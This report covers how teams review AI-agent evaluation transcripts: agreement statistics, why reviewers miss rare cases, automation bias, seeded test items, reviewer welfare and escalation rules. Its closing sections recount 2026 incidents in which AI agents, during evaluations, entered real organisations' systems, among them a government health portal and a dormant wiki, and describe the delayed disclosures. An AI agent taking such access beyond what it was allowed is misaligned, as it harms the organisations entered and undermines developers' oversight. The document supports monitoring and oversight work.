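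The trial's final results were published in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI support, and the whole interval fell within that limit. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

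MASAI supports the idea that a good scanner can direct second readings to where they are most useful. It doesn't show that a second human reader is useless, because the radiologists in the AI group had the software's marks to help them and two people still read the most suspicious examinations. The scanner also has to be good. In the comparison of software versions, the older one, which MASAI used, gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found but to only 45% of the interval cancers. A team could use scanner scores to direct second reviews or, as Dubois and colleagues suggest, use several model judges to pick out items that are hard to classify. It should also send some low-scoring items to two people, because a missed behaviour in a transcript may never come to light, whereas many cancers missed by breast screening are eventually found when the patients fall ill.

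Abstract screening gives a more direct comparison of one reader with two. Researchers who compile a systematic review first read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies to obtain in full. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner et al., 2020) reports a randomised trial on an online platform, where 280 people made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts. Single reviewers missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. Pairs also let through more irrelevant abstracts, correctly excluding 69% of them, compared with 79% for single reviewers. Both differences would be expected if one vote is enough to keep an abstract.

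This is the strongest evidence for double review if a team's main worry is missing something. Double review also creates more work afterwards. Out of 1,000 irrelevant items, pairs with these error rates would pass on about 310, and single reviewers about 210. The benefit may also be smaller for long transcripts than for short abstracts, because two tired reviewers could easily miss the same message in a long transcript.

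### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 items. Both flag 10 of them, each flags another 10 alone, and neither flags the remaining 970. They agree on 980 items, or 98%, but a third person who marked every item as clear without opening it would also agree with either reviewer 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

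*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged items at random at her usual rate. Both reviewers flag 20 items in 1,000, or 2%, so *p*ₑ is 0.02² + 0.98², or 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, which is what the person who opened nothing would score.

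When a behaviour is rare, almost all the agreement between reviewers is on items where it did not occur. Of the 30 items flagged by at least one reviewer, both flagged only 10. A report should give these counts as well as kappa, because kappa depends heavily on a few items. If each reviewer had also flagged two of the items that only the other flagged, kappa would have been 0.63.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers are poor, because kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of the other items, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.80 if half the items are real cases, but 0.42 if only 1% are. A team therefore shouldn't compare kappas between pools where the behaviour is common and pools where it is rare, or apply one pass mark to both.

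Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the recorded answers among the items. In the example, the reviewers disagree on 2% of items, and shuffling their 40 flags and 1,960 clear answers would produce disagreement on about 3.92%. Alpha is 0.49, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Its advantage is that it works with any number of reviewers and doesn't require everyone to read every item, which suits a shared queue. It can also give disagreements different weights, so that "none" against "severe" counts for more than "moderate" against "severe". Alpha is just as sensitive as kappa to how rare flags are.

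A recent AI evaluation shows how the mix of passes and failures affects kappa. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built working copies of phone apps from recordings of people using the real ones, to train AI agents. A language model compared runs in the copies with the original recordings, without knowing which method had built each copy. It checked six features and counted missing evidence as a failure. People then labelled 1,200 of the same cases blind and agreed with the model on 90.2%. That agreement would give a kappa of about 0.80 if half the cases had passed, but only 0.46 if nine in ten had. The methods' pass rates ranged from 5% to 91%, so the higher kappa is more plausible. The human labels also ranked the methods in the same order as the model's.

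An adjudicator could read the roughly 118 cases in that evaluation where the people and the model disagreed. This would show which of them made more mistakes, but not how often both were wrong.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Kappa and alpha measure how much reviewers agree, not whether they are right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each person's error rates when the true answers are unknown. The paper applies it to anaesthetists' judgements of whether patients were fit for a general anaesthetic.

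The method starts with a rough guess about each item, such as the majority vote. Treating that guess as correct, it calculates how common the behaviour is, what share of real cases each reviewer catches and what share of other items they wrongly flag. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is a real case, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

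For a given item, the calculation compares two products:

real case: *π* × (the chance of each reviewer's answer if the case is real)

no case: (1 − *π*) × (the chance of each reviewer's answer if it isn't)

where *π* is the share of items that are real cases. Suppose *π* is 2%, and three reviewers each catch 80% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If two of them flag an item, the probability that it is real is 96%. If only one does, it is 6%. But if that one reviewer wrongly flags only one innocent item in a thousand, her lone vote raises the probability to 40%. A majority vote would reject the item either way.

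Two reviewers aren't enough to estimate both the number of real cases and each reviewer's error rates. The 1,000 items in the earlier example could contain 40 real cases, with each reviewer catching half, both missing the same 10, and neither raising a false alarm. Those 10 would never reach an adjudicator. But the counts would be the same if there were about 10 real cases and each reviewer caught all of them but wrongly flagged about 1% of the other items. The team can't tell from the votes which is true, because two reviewers give three independent counts and the model has five unknowns. Three reviewers give seven counts for seven unknowns, so a team that wants these estimates should have at least three people read a common sample.

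The method also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three overlook the same kind of deception, the method will estimate that they are accurate and that the deception is absent. Seeded items, whose answers the team knows, can expose some of these shared mistakes. The estimates are also rough when the sample contains few real cases.

### What a disagreement means

Sometimes one reviewer has missed a message or misread a command, and she changes her mind when a colleague points to the passage. These mistakes tend to be scattered across different kinds of item, or to come mostly from one person, who may need training or a break.

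If disagreements cluster around one kind of item, the rubric is more likely to be at fault. Both reviewers cite the same passage and give sensible reasons, but they read the definition differently. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, for example, one annotator counted repeated calculations that the definition excluded. The adjudicator can settle one such item, but reviewers will keep disagreeing about similar items until the rubric's owners clarify the wording. The owners then have to find the earlier items that the change affects, including those on which both reviewers agreed.

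A team can distinguish mistakes from real differences in judgment by giving both reviewers some of the disputed items again a few weeks later, without telling them the items are repeats. A reviewer who reverses her own answer probably made a mistake the first time. If both reviewers repeat their answers, another look at the transcript is unlikely to resolve the dispute.

Other disagreements remain even when the facts and the wording are clear. Two reviewers may agree on what a chatbot told a user about drug doses but disagree about whether frank information protects people who would take the drug anyway or encourages drug use. OpenAI's staff reportedly had such a dispute over referring users to the police, in which investigators stressed the danger and lawyers stressed privacy. Neither side had misread the conversations. An adjudicator who picks a side in such a case is making policy, so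 the decision should be made openly by someone with the authority to make policy. Until then, the team can report that its reviewers were divided and by how much.

These situations are easier to tell apart if the form has separate fields for what happened, which part of the rubric applies and how serious the behaviour is. Reviewers who disagree only about seriousness don't need to search the transcript for something they missed.

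The team should keep the reviewers' original votes, from before any discussion, beside the settled finding. Without them, nobody can calculate kappa or estimate error rates, and an item that divided the reviewers looks the same as one they all agreed on. The votes can also matter long after the evaluation ends. In the PARAGON-HF trial, experts later reassessed the heart-failure admissions using less strict criteria that allowed for degrees of probability. The trial's borderline result became nominally positive, as it had been when based on the local doctors' original reports.

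## Why reviewers miss things, and how to measure it

A team has to test its reviewers on items with known answers to find out how many cases they all miss. Most of the research on why careful people overlook things comes from X-ray screening, hospitals and content moderation, so it applies to long transcripts only by analogy.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background, roughly as a baggage screener would. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the 1% rate, 12 people each viewed 2,000 images, about 20 of which contained a tool.

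Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained security staff also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 15 of the cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The six knew they were in a study the second time, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

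A reviewer can miss more cases without getting worse at telling them apart. Suppose every item gives her an impression of how suspicious it is, on a scale where innocent items average 0 and real cases average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If she flags everything above 1.25, she misses 11% of real cases and wrongly flags 11% of innocent ones. If she moves her threshold up to 2, she misses 31% and wrongly flags 2%. Signal detection theory separates the two things with the formulas

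*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, is 2.5 at both thresholds, while the criterion, *c*, rises from 0 to 0.75.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in reluctance, so the average shift may be too high. In the mammography experiment, however, the error rates imply that sensitivity fell somewhat, from a *d*′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic. If reviewers miss targets mostly because their threshold for reporting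 is too high, that is another reason to let first reviewers answer "can't rule it out".

Feedback after every trial made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. A review tool that marked each correct "clear" could therefore do harm. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect in sorting tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people widened a category as its members became scarcer. A reviewer judging whether an agent was deceptive is both sorting and searching, so she might start to flag mild cases and still overlook one bad command in a long run.

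People also tend to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An evaluation may contain plenty of cheating but very little of one particular kind, which reviewers may then miss.

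Reviewers miss some things because they answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that people often caught their own mistakes if they could correct their last answer. Later work found that this helped less in harder searches, but a team loses little by letting reviewers reopen an item they have just submitted.

None of these experiments used long texts. A mammogram fits on a screen, but someone reading a transcript may stop before the message that matters. The review tool could record which messages appeared on the reviewer's screen. When she misses a case, the team would then know whether she never reached the evidence, which suggests she needed a better excerpt, or read it and dismissed it, which suggests a problem with training or the rubric.

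### Deference to a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

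| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying the figures directly to practice. Experience may protect people better on other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when software raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%, but each group contributed only 30 readings per condition.

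A missing flag can mislead reviewers as much as a wrong one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers used a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, and eye tracking showed that they looked at those images slightly less. But when the tool gave false prompts, they correctly cleared more of those cases than they had unaided. The unaided reading always came first, so the order may have affected the results.

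For a review team, this means that hiding the scanner's label until the reviewer has answered isn't enough if the screen still highlights suspicious passages. An unhighlighted transcript amounts to a suggestion that nothing is wrong. (Automation bias doesn't make AI support useless, since the MASAI trial found more cancers with it overall.)

People also tend to follow language models' answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelling deliberately ambiguous material anchored on the labels a model suggested. It is unclear whether experts would resist this. If people anchor on a scanner's labels while validating it, their labels will match the scanner's partly because they copied them, which will inflate its F1 score.

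Reviewers may still need help with long runs. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) argues that thorough human review of a single transcript is often feasible only with AI assistance. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators could use a model's factual summaries to navigate a run. The summaries contained no judgements about what had gone wrong, and annotators had to support each answer with evidence from the original record. This seems a sensible compromise, though a summary that omits the crucial step could mislead a reviewer just as a missing flag could.

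### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to a warning after they have seen it many times. Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. At two large medical centres covered by *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, the override rate for allergy warnings rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. This rise is consistent with alert fatigue, but it could also have happened because the warnings became less useful.

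Overriding a warning can be appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings about drug combinations. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. The other 158, almost a third, exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Reviewing flagged transcripts is easier in one respect, because the flags don't interrupt the reviewer's other work. But with an "overzealous" scanner, the kind CAISI recommends, she may dismiss 19 items for each one she confirms, and could start to mistake real problems for false alarms. A team can have a colleague recheck a random sample of the dismissals from each scanner. It should also keep alarms about serious harm out of the noisy queue, since fatigue with one kind of warning can reduce attention to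 others.

### How accurately people judge agent transcripts

A few recent studies have tested people on records of agents' runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer science students tried to find the step that caused each failure. Among 310 pairs of answers on the same run, 40.3% named the same step and 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. If each run has one correct step, at least one student was wrong in the other 59.7% of pairs, so the students' average accuracy on these runs was at most about 70% and may have been much lower.

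*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares human and model judgments of where an agent's run went wrong with estimates of the agent's chance of success at each point. One person with a software background read 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones without knowing which were which. The reader avoided flagging the successful runs, but mostly placed the decisive mistake where the chance of success had already fallen or wasn't changing. One reader is weak evidence about people in general, though Claude Opus 5.5 and the other models made similar mistakes.

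Reviewers agree more often on narrower questions. In the calculator study by Adeniji and colleagues, the two blind annotators agreed on which value the agent had used afterwards in 32 of 35 events. They agreed on whether it had quietly replaced the faulty value in only 24 of 42 (kappa 0.17). This is another reason for the form to have a separate field for what happened.

These studies mostly concern where a failure began or how to describe an event. Safety reviewers often have to decide whether something rare happened at all, and their team has to measure for itself how well they do that.

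### Seeded items

A seeded item is one with a known answer that the team puts in the queue unannounced. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which airports use. Software adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below the standard have to take further training. A moderation team could do the same with posts that a panel has already judged.

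Evans and colleagues used the method in a working hospital. They gave each inserted mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and medical history, and blocked it from the official records. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned that the case was a test. Review software needs a similar safeguard, or a seeded break-in could set off a real emergency response.

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded cases. Her estimated miss rate is 10%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%, so she may be missing very few real cases or almost a third of them.

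| Seeded cases | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% |
| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 200 | 20 | 6% to 15% |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% |

The number needed for a margin of *m* on either side is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With a miss rate *p* of 10% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is about 140. If one in 20 items is a seeded case, a reviewer who reads 24 items a day would need 117 working days to see that many. Six reviewers together would reach 140 in about four weeks, but this would measure the team's miss rate, not each reviewer's. The mammography experiment had the same limit, since each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases.

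Managers should be slow to rank people on such numbers. When one reviewer catches 18 of 20 and another catches 14, the gap may be due to chance. Two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much nearly a quarter of the time.

Seeding one item in 20 also makes cases less rare, which may change how people read. Becker and colleagues tested this with 50 seeded images among 250 ordinary ones and found that people caught more of the rare targets. In a second experiment, people searched for two letters. When every seeded image contained the same one, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. A team that seeds only refusals may therefore make its reviewers better at finding refusals but no better at finding other cases.

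More seeding isn't always better. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% and compared this with double reading. In their more realistic experiment, people found a larger share of the targets but also raised more false alarms, and seeding didn't clearly improve their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Only 14 people, none of them radiologists, did the initial search. For a review team, seeding is better supported as a way to measure misses than as a substitute for a second reader. The measured miss rate applies only while the seeding continues.

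Reviewers learn to recognise seeded test items from small clues. An old transcript may have last year's dates, a retired model's habits or a link that no longer opens. If someone has inserted a bad action into an innocent run, the agent's later messages won't refer to it. Reviewers also tell each other about seeded items, so a team should retire an item once several people have seen it. The team can occasionally ask reviewers which items they think were tests. If they can tell, the miss rate only measures how well they review when they know someone is checking.

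Confirmed cases are the easiest to reuse, but they are probably easier to spot than the ones the team misses, because somebody has already caught them. Evans and colleagues included some mammograms that radiologists had originally read as clear but that showed visible cancer in hindsight. A review team could similarly use cases that it first found in its unflagged sample. It should also seed some harmless transcripts, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score.

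### Distress, protections and speed targets

Some evaluation work involves graphic violence, child abuse or instructions for hurting people. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed moderators about how often they saw material that distressed them. Those who saw it daily scored 4.5 points higher on psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 8.7 points higher on secondary trauma (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's trauma). The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as people who saw such material less often. Daily exposure may therefore be especially harmful, though a survey can't rule out that people who are already distressed find more material distressing.

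Red-teamers have an added burden because, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out, they have to coax the disturbing material out of the model themselves, document it and then start again.

The survey links frequent exposure with harm, but it doesn't test the effect of employer protections. It supports limits on exposure only indirectly, and it doesn't show whether any of the measures below preserves accuracy. The table gives reasons to expect an effect, but a team would need to check whether there is one.

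| Protection | Possible benefit | Possible effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exposure | Fewer days with distressing material | Less tired reviewers, but a longer queue unless the team adds people |
| Greyscale or blurred images | Less vivid material | May hide a colour or detail that decides the case |
| Rotation to other work | Time to recover | A returning reviewer may have forgotten the rubric or missed a change to it |
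| Right to decline an item | Control over what a person sees | Little, if someone equally qualified takes the item |
| Counselling and peer support | Help with distress | Probably little |

For text, the nearest equivalent to showing images in greyscale is to collapse a graphic passage behind a neutral warning and let the reviewer expand it. If a model-written summary replaces the passage, a mistake in the summary could hide the evidence.

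Letting reviewers decline disturbing items can shift the harm to their colleagues. If six reviewers share 12 such items a week, each reads two. If four of them decline, the other two read six each, more than one per working day. The team should count how many each person reads and cap that number, even for volunteers.

Support is hard to evaluate in the same way. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracks moderators' self-reported wellbeing over 18 months while they use a tailored psychological programme. Measures of wellbeing can't show whether support changes the accuracy of moderators' decisions.

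Seeded items could show whether a protection affects accuracy, but a small team will struggle to collect enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, it would need about 200 seeded items with the protection and 200 without. The team can reasonably offer support and the right to decline without waiting for that evidence, but blurring calls for more care because it removes information.

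Speed targets could worsen both accuracy and distress. When only 1% of items are real cases, "clear" is the quickest answer and is right 99% of the time, so a reviewer who stops reading early meets her target and seems accurate. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), people took 8 to 12 minutes to evaluate each agent run. A target of ten runs an hour would allow only six minutes for each.

The evidence that haste causes misses is indirect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the time for double reading from 21 seconds to 13, and sensitivity fell by 7% while specificity rose by 28%. The AI's suggestions could explain these changes just as well as the faster reading could. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of time limits across experiments, and Becker and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay did not eliminate the low-prevalence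 effect. Giving reviewers more time may not prevent misses, though speed targets still give them a reason to skim.

A faster reviewer also sees more disturbing material. If one item in 30 is disturbing, someone who reads 24 a day sees no disturbing items on about 44% of days. At 40 a day, that falls to 26%. A target also penalises reviewers for declining an item or taking a break after a disturbing one. The team still needs average review times to plan staffing, but it can collect them without setting individual targets. If managers want faster work, they should compare the catch rate on seeded items before and after the change.

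## Escalating, acting on and appealing a finding

A reviewer who catches a serious case usually lacks the authority to act on it. She has to escalate it, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise when a stated condition is met and within a set time. In the ten-person team described earlier, she can judge a transcript, but only the release decision-maker can delay a launch. If the team hasn't agreed who acts, how quickly, and what happens if that person doesn't answer, it will have to work this out while the problem continues.

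### Severity levels and the authority to stop

The levels below would suit a team of that size. The time limits are illustrative.

| Level | Example | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent may have reached a real organisation's network | The administrator on call stops the run; a safety lead outside the team decides whether it may resume and whom to notify | Stop at once; decide within four hours | The run stays stopped, and a deputy notifies the organisation |
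| High | A confirmed dangerous ability that could affect a release | Release decision-maker | Two working days | The release waits |
| Moderate | A fault that changes a reported result, such as B4's refusals | Adjudicator | Five working days | The report carries a warning |
| Low | Unclear wording in the rubric that hasn't changed a finding | The rubric's owners | Next revision | The problem stays on the list |

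Stopping a run should be easier than restarting it. Anyone who reads transcripts should be able to ask the administrator for a stop without waiting for a second reviewer. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* is the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of the pause, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a pause wastes $20,000 of computing time and a break-in would do $2 million of damage. Pausing then makes sense whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real, even if 19 out of 20 of the scanner's alarms are false. Delaying a release costs far more, but there is usually time to check the evidence first.

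The default in the last column should be the outcome that is easier to undo. Meta's cross-check programme did the opposite when it let doubtful decisions take effect because nobody had reviewed them in time.

People can still disagree about how to apply written levels. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. Outside safety experts said that this rating required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. A team can look for such ambiguities in advance by giving several people the same past cases and checking whether they choose the same level.

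Some incidents don't fit any level. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had kept quiet because the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode fits neither category cleanly. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to stay silent, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. A team therefore needs a named person to decide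 on cases that fit no level, and reviewers need a way to reach someone other than their own managers.

OpenAI published a procedure on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets for publication: six business days if a case needs little further work, 12 if it needs a minor investigation, and no fixed limit if it is complex. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have counted as complex.

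The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. This is partly justified. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* quotes OpenAI's example of a model that discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, where early publication could help attackers. OpenAI says it aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible even in complex cases. A firmer rule would set one deadline for privately warning those affected and a later one for the public report.

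### The data monitoring committee

Clinical trials have a separate data monitoring committee that advises on whether to stop the trial. It is a small group, usually doctors and at least one statistician, that examines the results while the trial is running. Unlike an endpoint committee, it compares the treatment groups and can learn which is which, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a drug was harming people.

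The sponsor, often the drug's maker, normally doesn't see these comparisons. A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team prepares them, and the committee discusses them in a closed session. A sponsor that knew its drug was doing badly could change the trial partway through to improve the result, just as a developer that saw partial evaluation results could retrain its model on the tasks it was failing. Committee members should have no financial interest in the outcome and no part in running the trial, although the sponsor commonly appoints and pays them.

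The committee agrees on stopping boundaries before it sees any results, because repeated checks produce false alarms. Suppose two treatments are equally good. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. If the committee tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary corrects for this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. At check *k* of *K*, the observed difference divided by its standard error has to exceed

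*C* × √(*K*/*k*)

For five checks and an overall error rate of 5%, *C* is about 2.04.

| Check | Difference needed, in standard errors | Equivalent *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

An evaluation team could use the same boundary to compare a new model's cheating rate with an older model's after each batch of findings. Drug trial committees often require less evidence to protect patients from harm than to declare a drug effective. A statistical boundary makes no sense for some findings, such as a break-in to a real network, where one confirmed case is enough to stop a run.

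When a trial crosses a boundary, the committee also considers side effects and the quality of the data, and then usually recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the decision. A committee that advised an AI developer on a release could work the same way, but its advice would carry more weight if the developer promised in advance to publish any recommendation it rejected and its reasons for rejecting it.

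An evaluation team sometimes has to act much faster than a monitoring committee, which may meet every few months, because an agent can do damage in minutes. The team can use a committee for release decisions, but it still needs someone on call who can stop a run without waiting for approval.

### How long notification took in 2026

Four incidents from 2026 show which steps take up the time between an event and its publication. In the best documented, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Its dates for the event and the first email match those in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), after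 adjusting for the time difference between Australia and the United States. The date of publication comes from Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notification of those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
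| Anthropic's three breaches during evaluations | From April | By 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Not established | Not established | September, when Google confirmed it |
| UK AISI's evaluation runs | 25–28 July | Not established | Not established | Early August |

The Medicare case took 97 days from event to publication. OpenAI's first known internal record came 54 days after the event. The company found the breach in a review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. The latest possible date of discovery is 12 August, so somebody may have noticed the breach earlier.

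OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a parliamentary inquiry two reasons for the delay. He said the company wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Neither answer shows who chose to wait, or whether anyone had argued for telling the agency sooner.

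The government was responsible for most of the delay in the last 14 days. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office was told on 19 September. In the meantime, the agency's head of information security had said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI publish nothing without mutual consent, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the silence that week.

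The "low" rating was defensible on technical grounds, since OpenAI had reported no sign of access to patients' records. But the prime minister later called the breach unacceptable and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive. A severity scale should account for whose system was entered as well as what data was exposed, because a government also cares that a foreign company's agent entered its systems.

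Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after finding its incidents and published three days later. Almost all of its delay was in detection, because the earliest breach dated from April and nobody looked for such cases until late July. Both companies already held the evidence but searched it only after a scandal. Searching old records is also expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen, and Kwon said this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

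The Gemini test lacks dates for discovery and notification, so it's unclear how much of the gap between May and September was due to slow detection and how much to slow disclosure. UK AISI's report followed its runs within about two weeks, which left little time for either delay.

A team can take two rules from the Medicare case. The time limit for the first warning should start when someone suspects a breach, and the warning can list what is still unknown. Kwon drew the same lesson, telling the inquiry that it was better to inform people with partial information. An escalation should count as delivered only when a named person has acknowledged it, and an email to a public inbox doesn't guarantee that.

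The people to warn may include rival developers. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, attributes incidents with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models to a misconfigured environment run by the same testing company, Irregular. If that is right, whoever discovered the fault first could have helped the others avoid it by telling them.

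### The Tumbler Ridge account

Deciding whether to escalate is harder for flagged conversations, because escalating one may mean sending the police to somebody's home. On 10 February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

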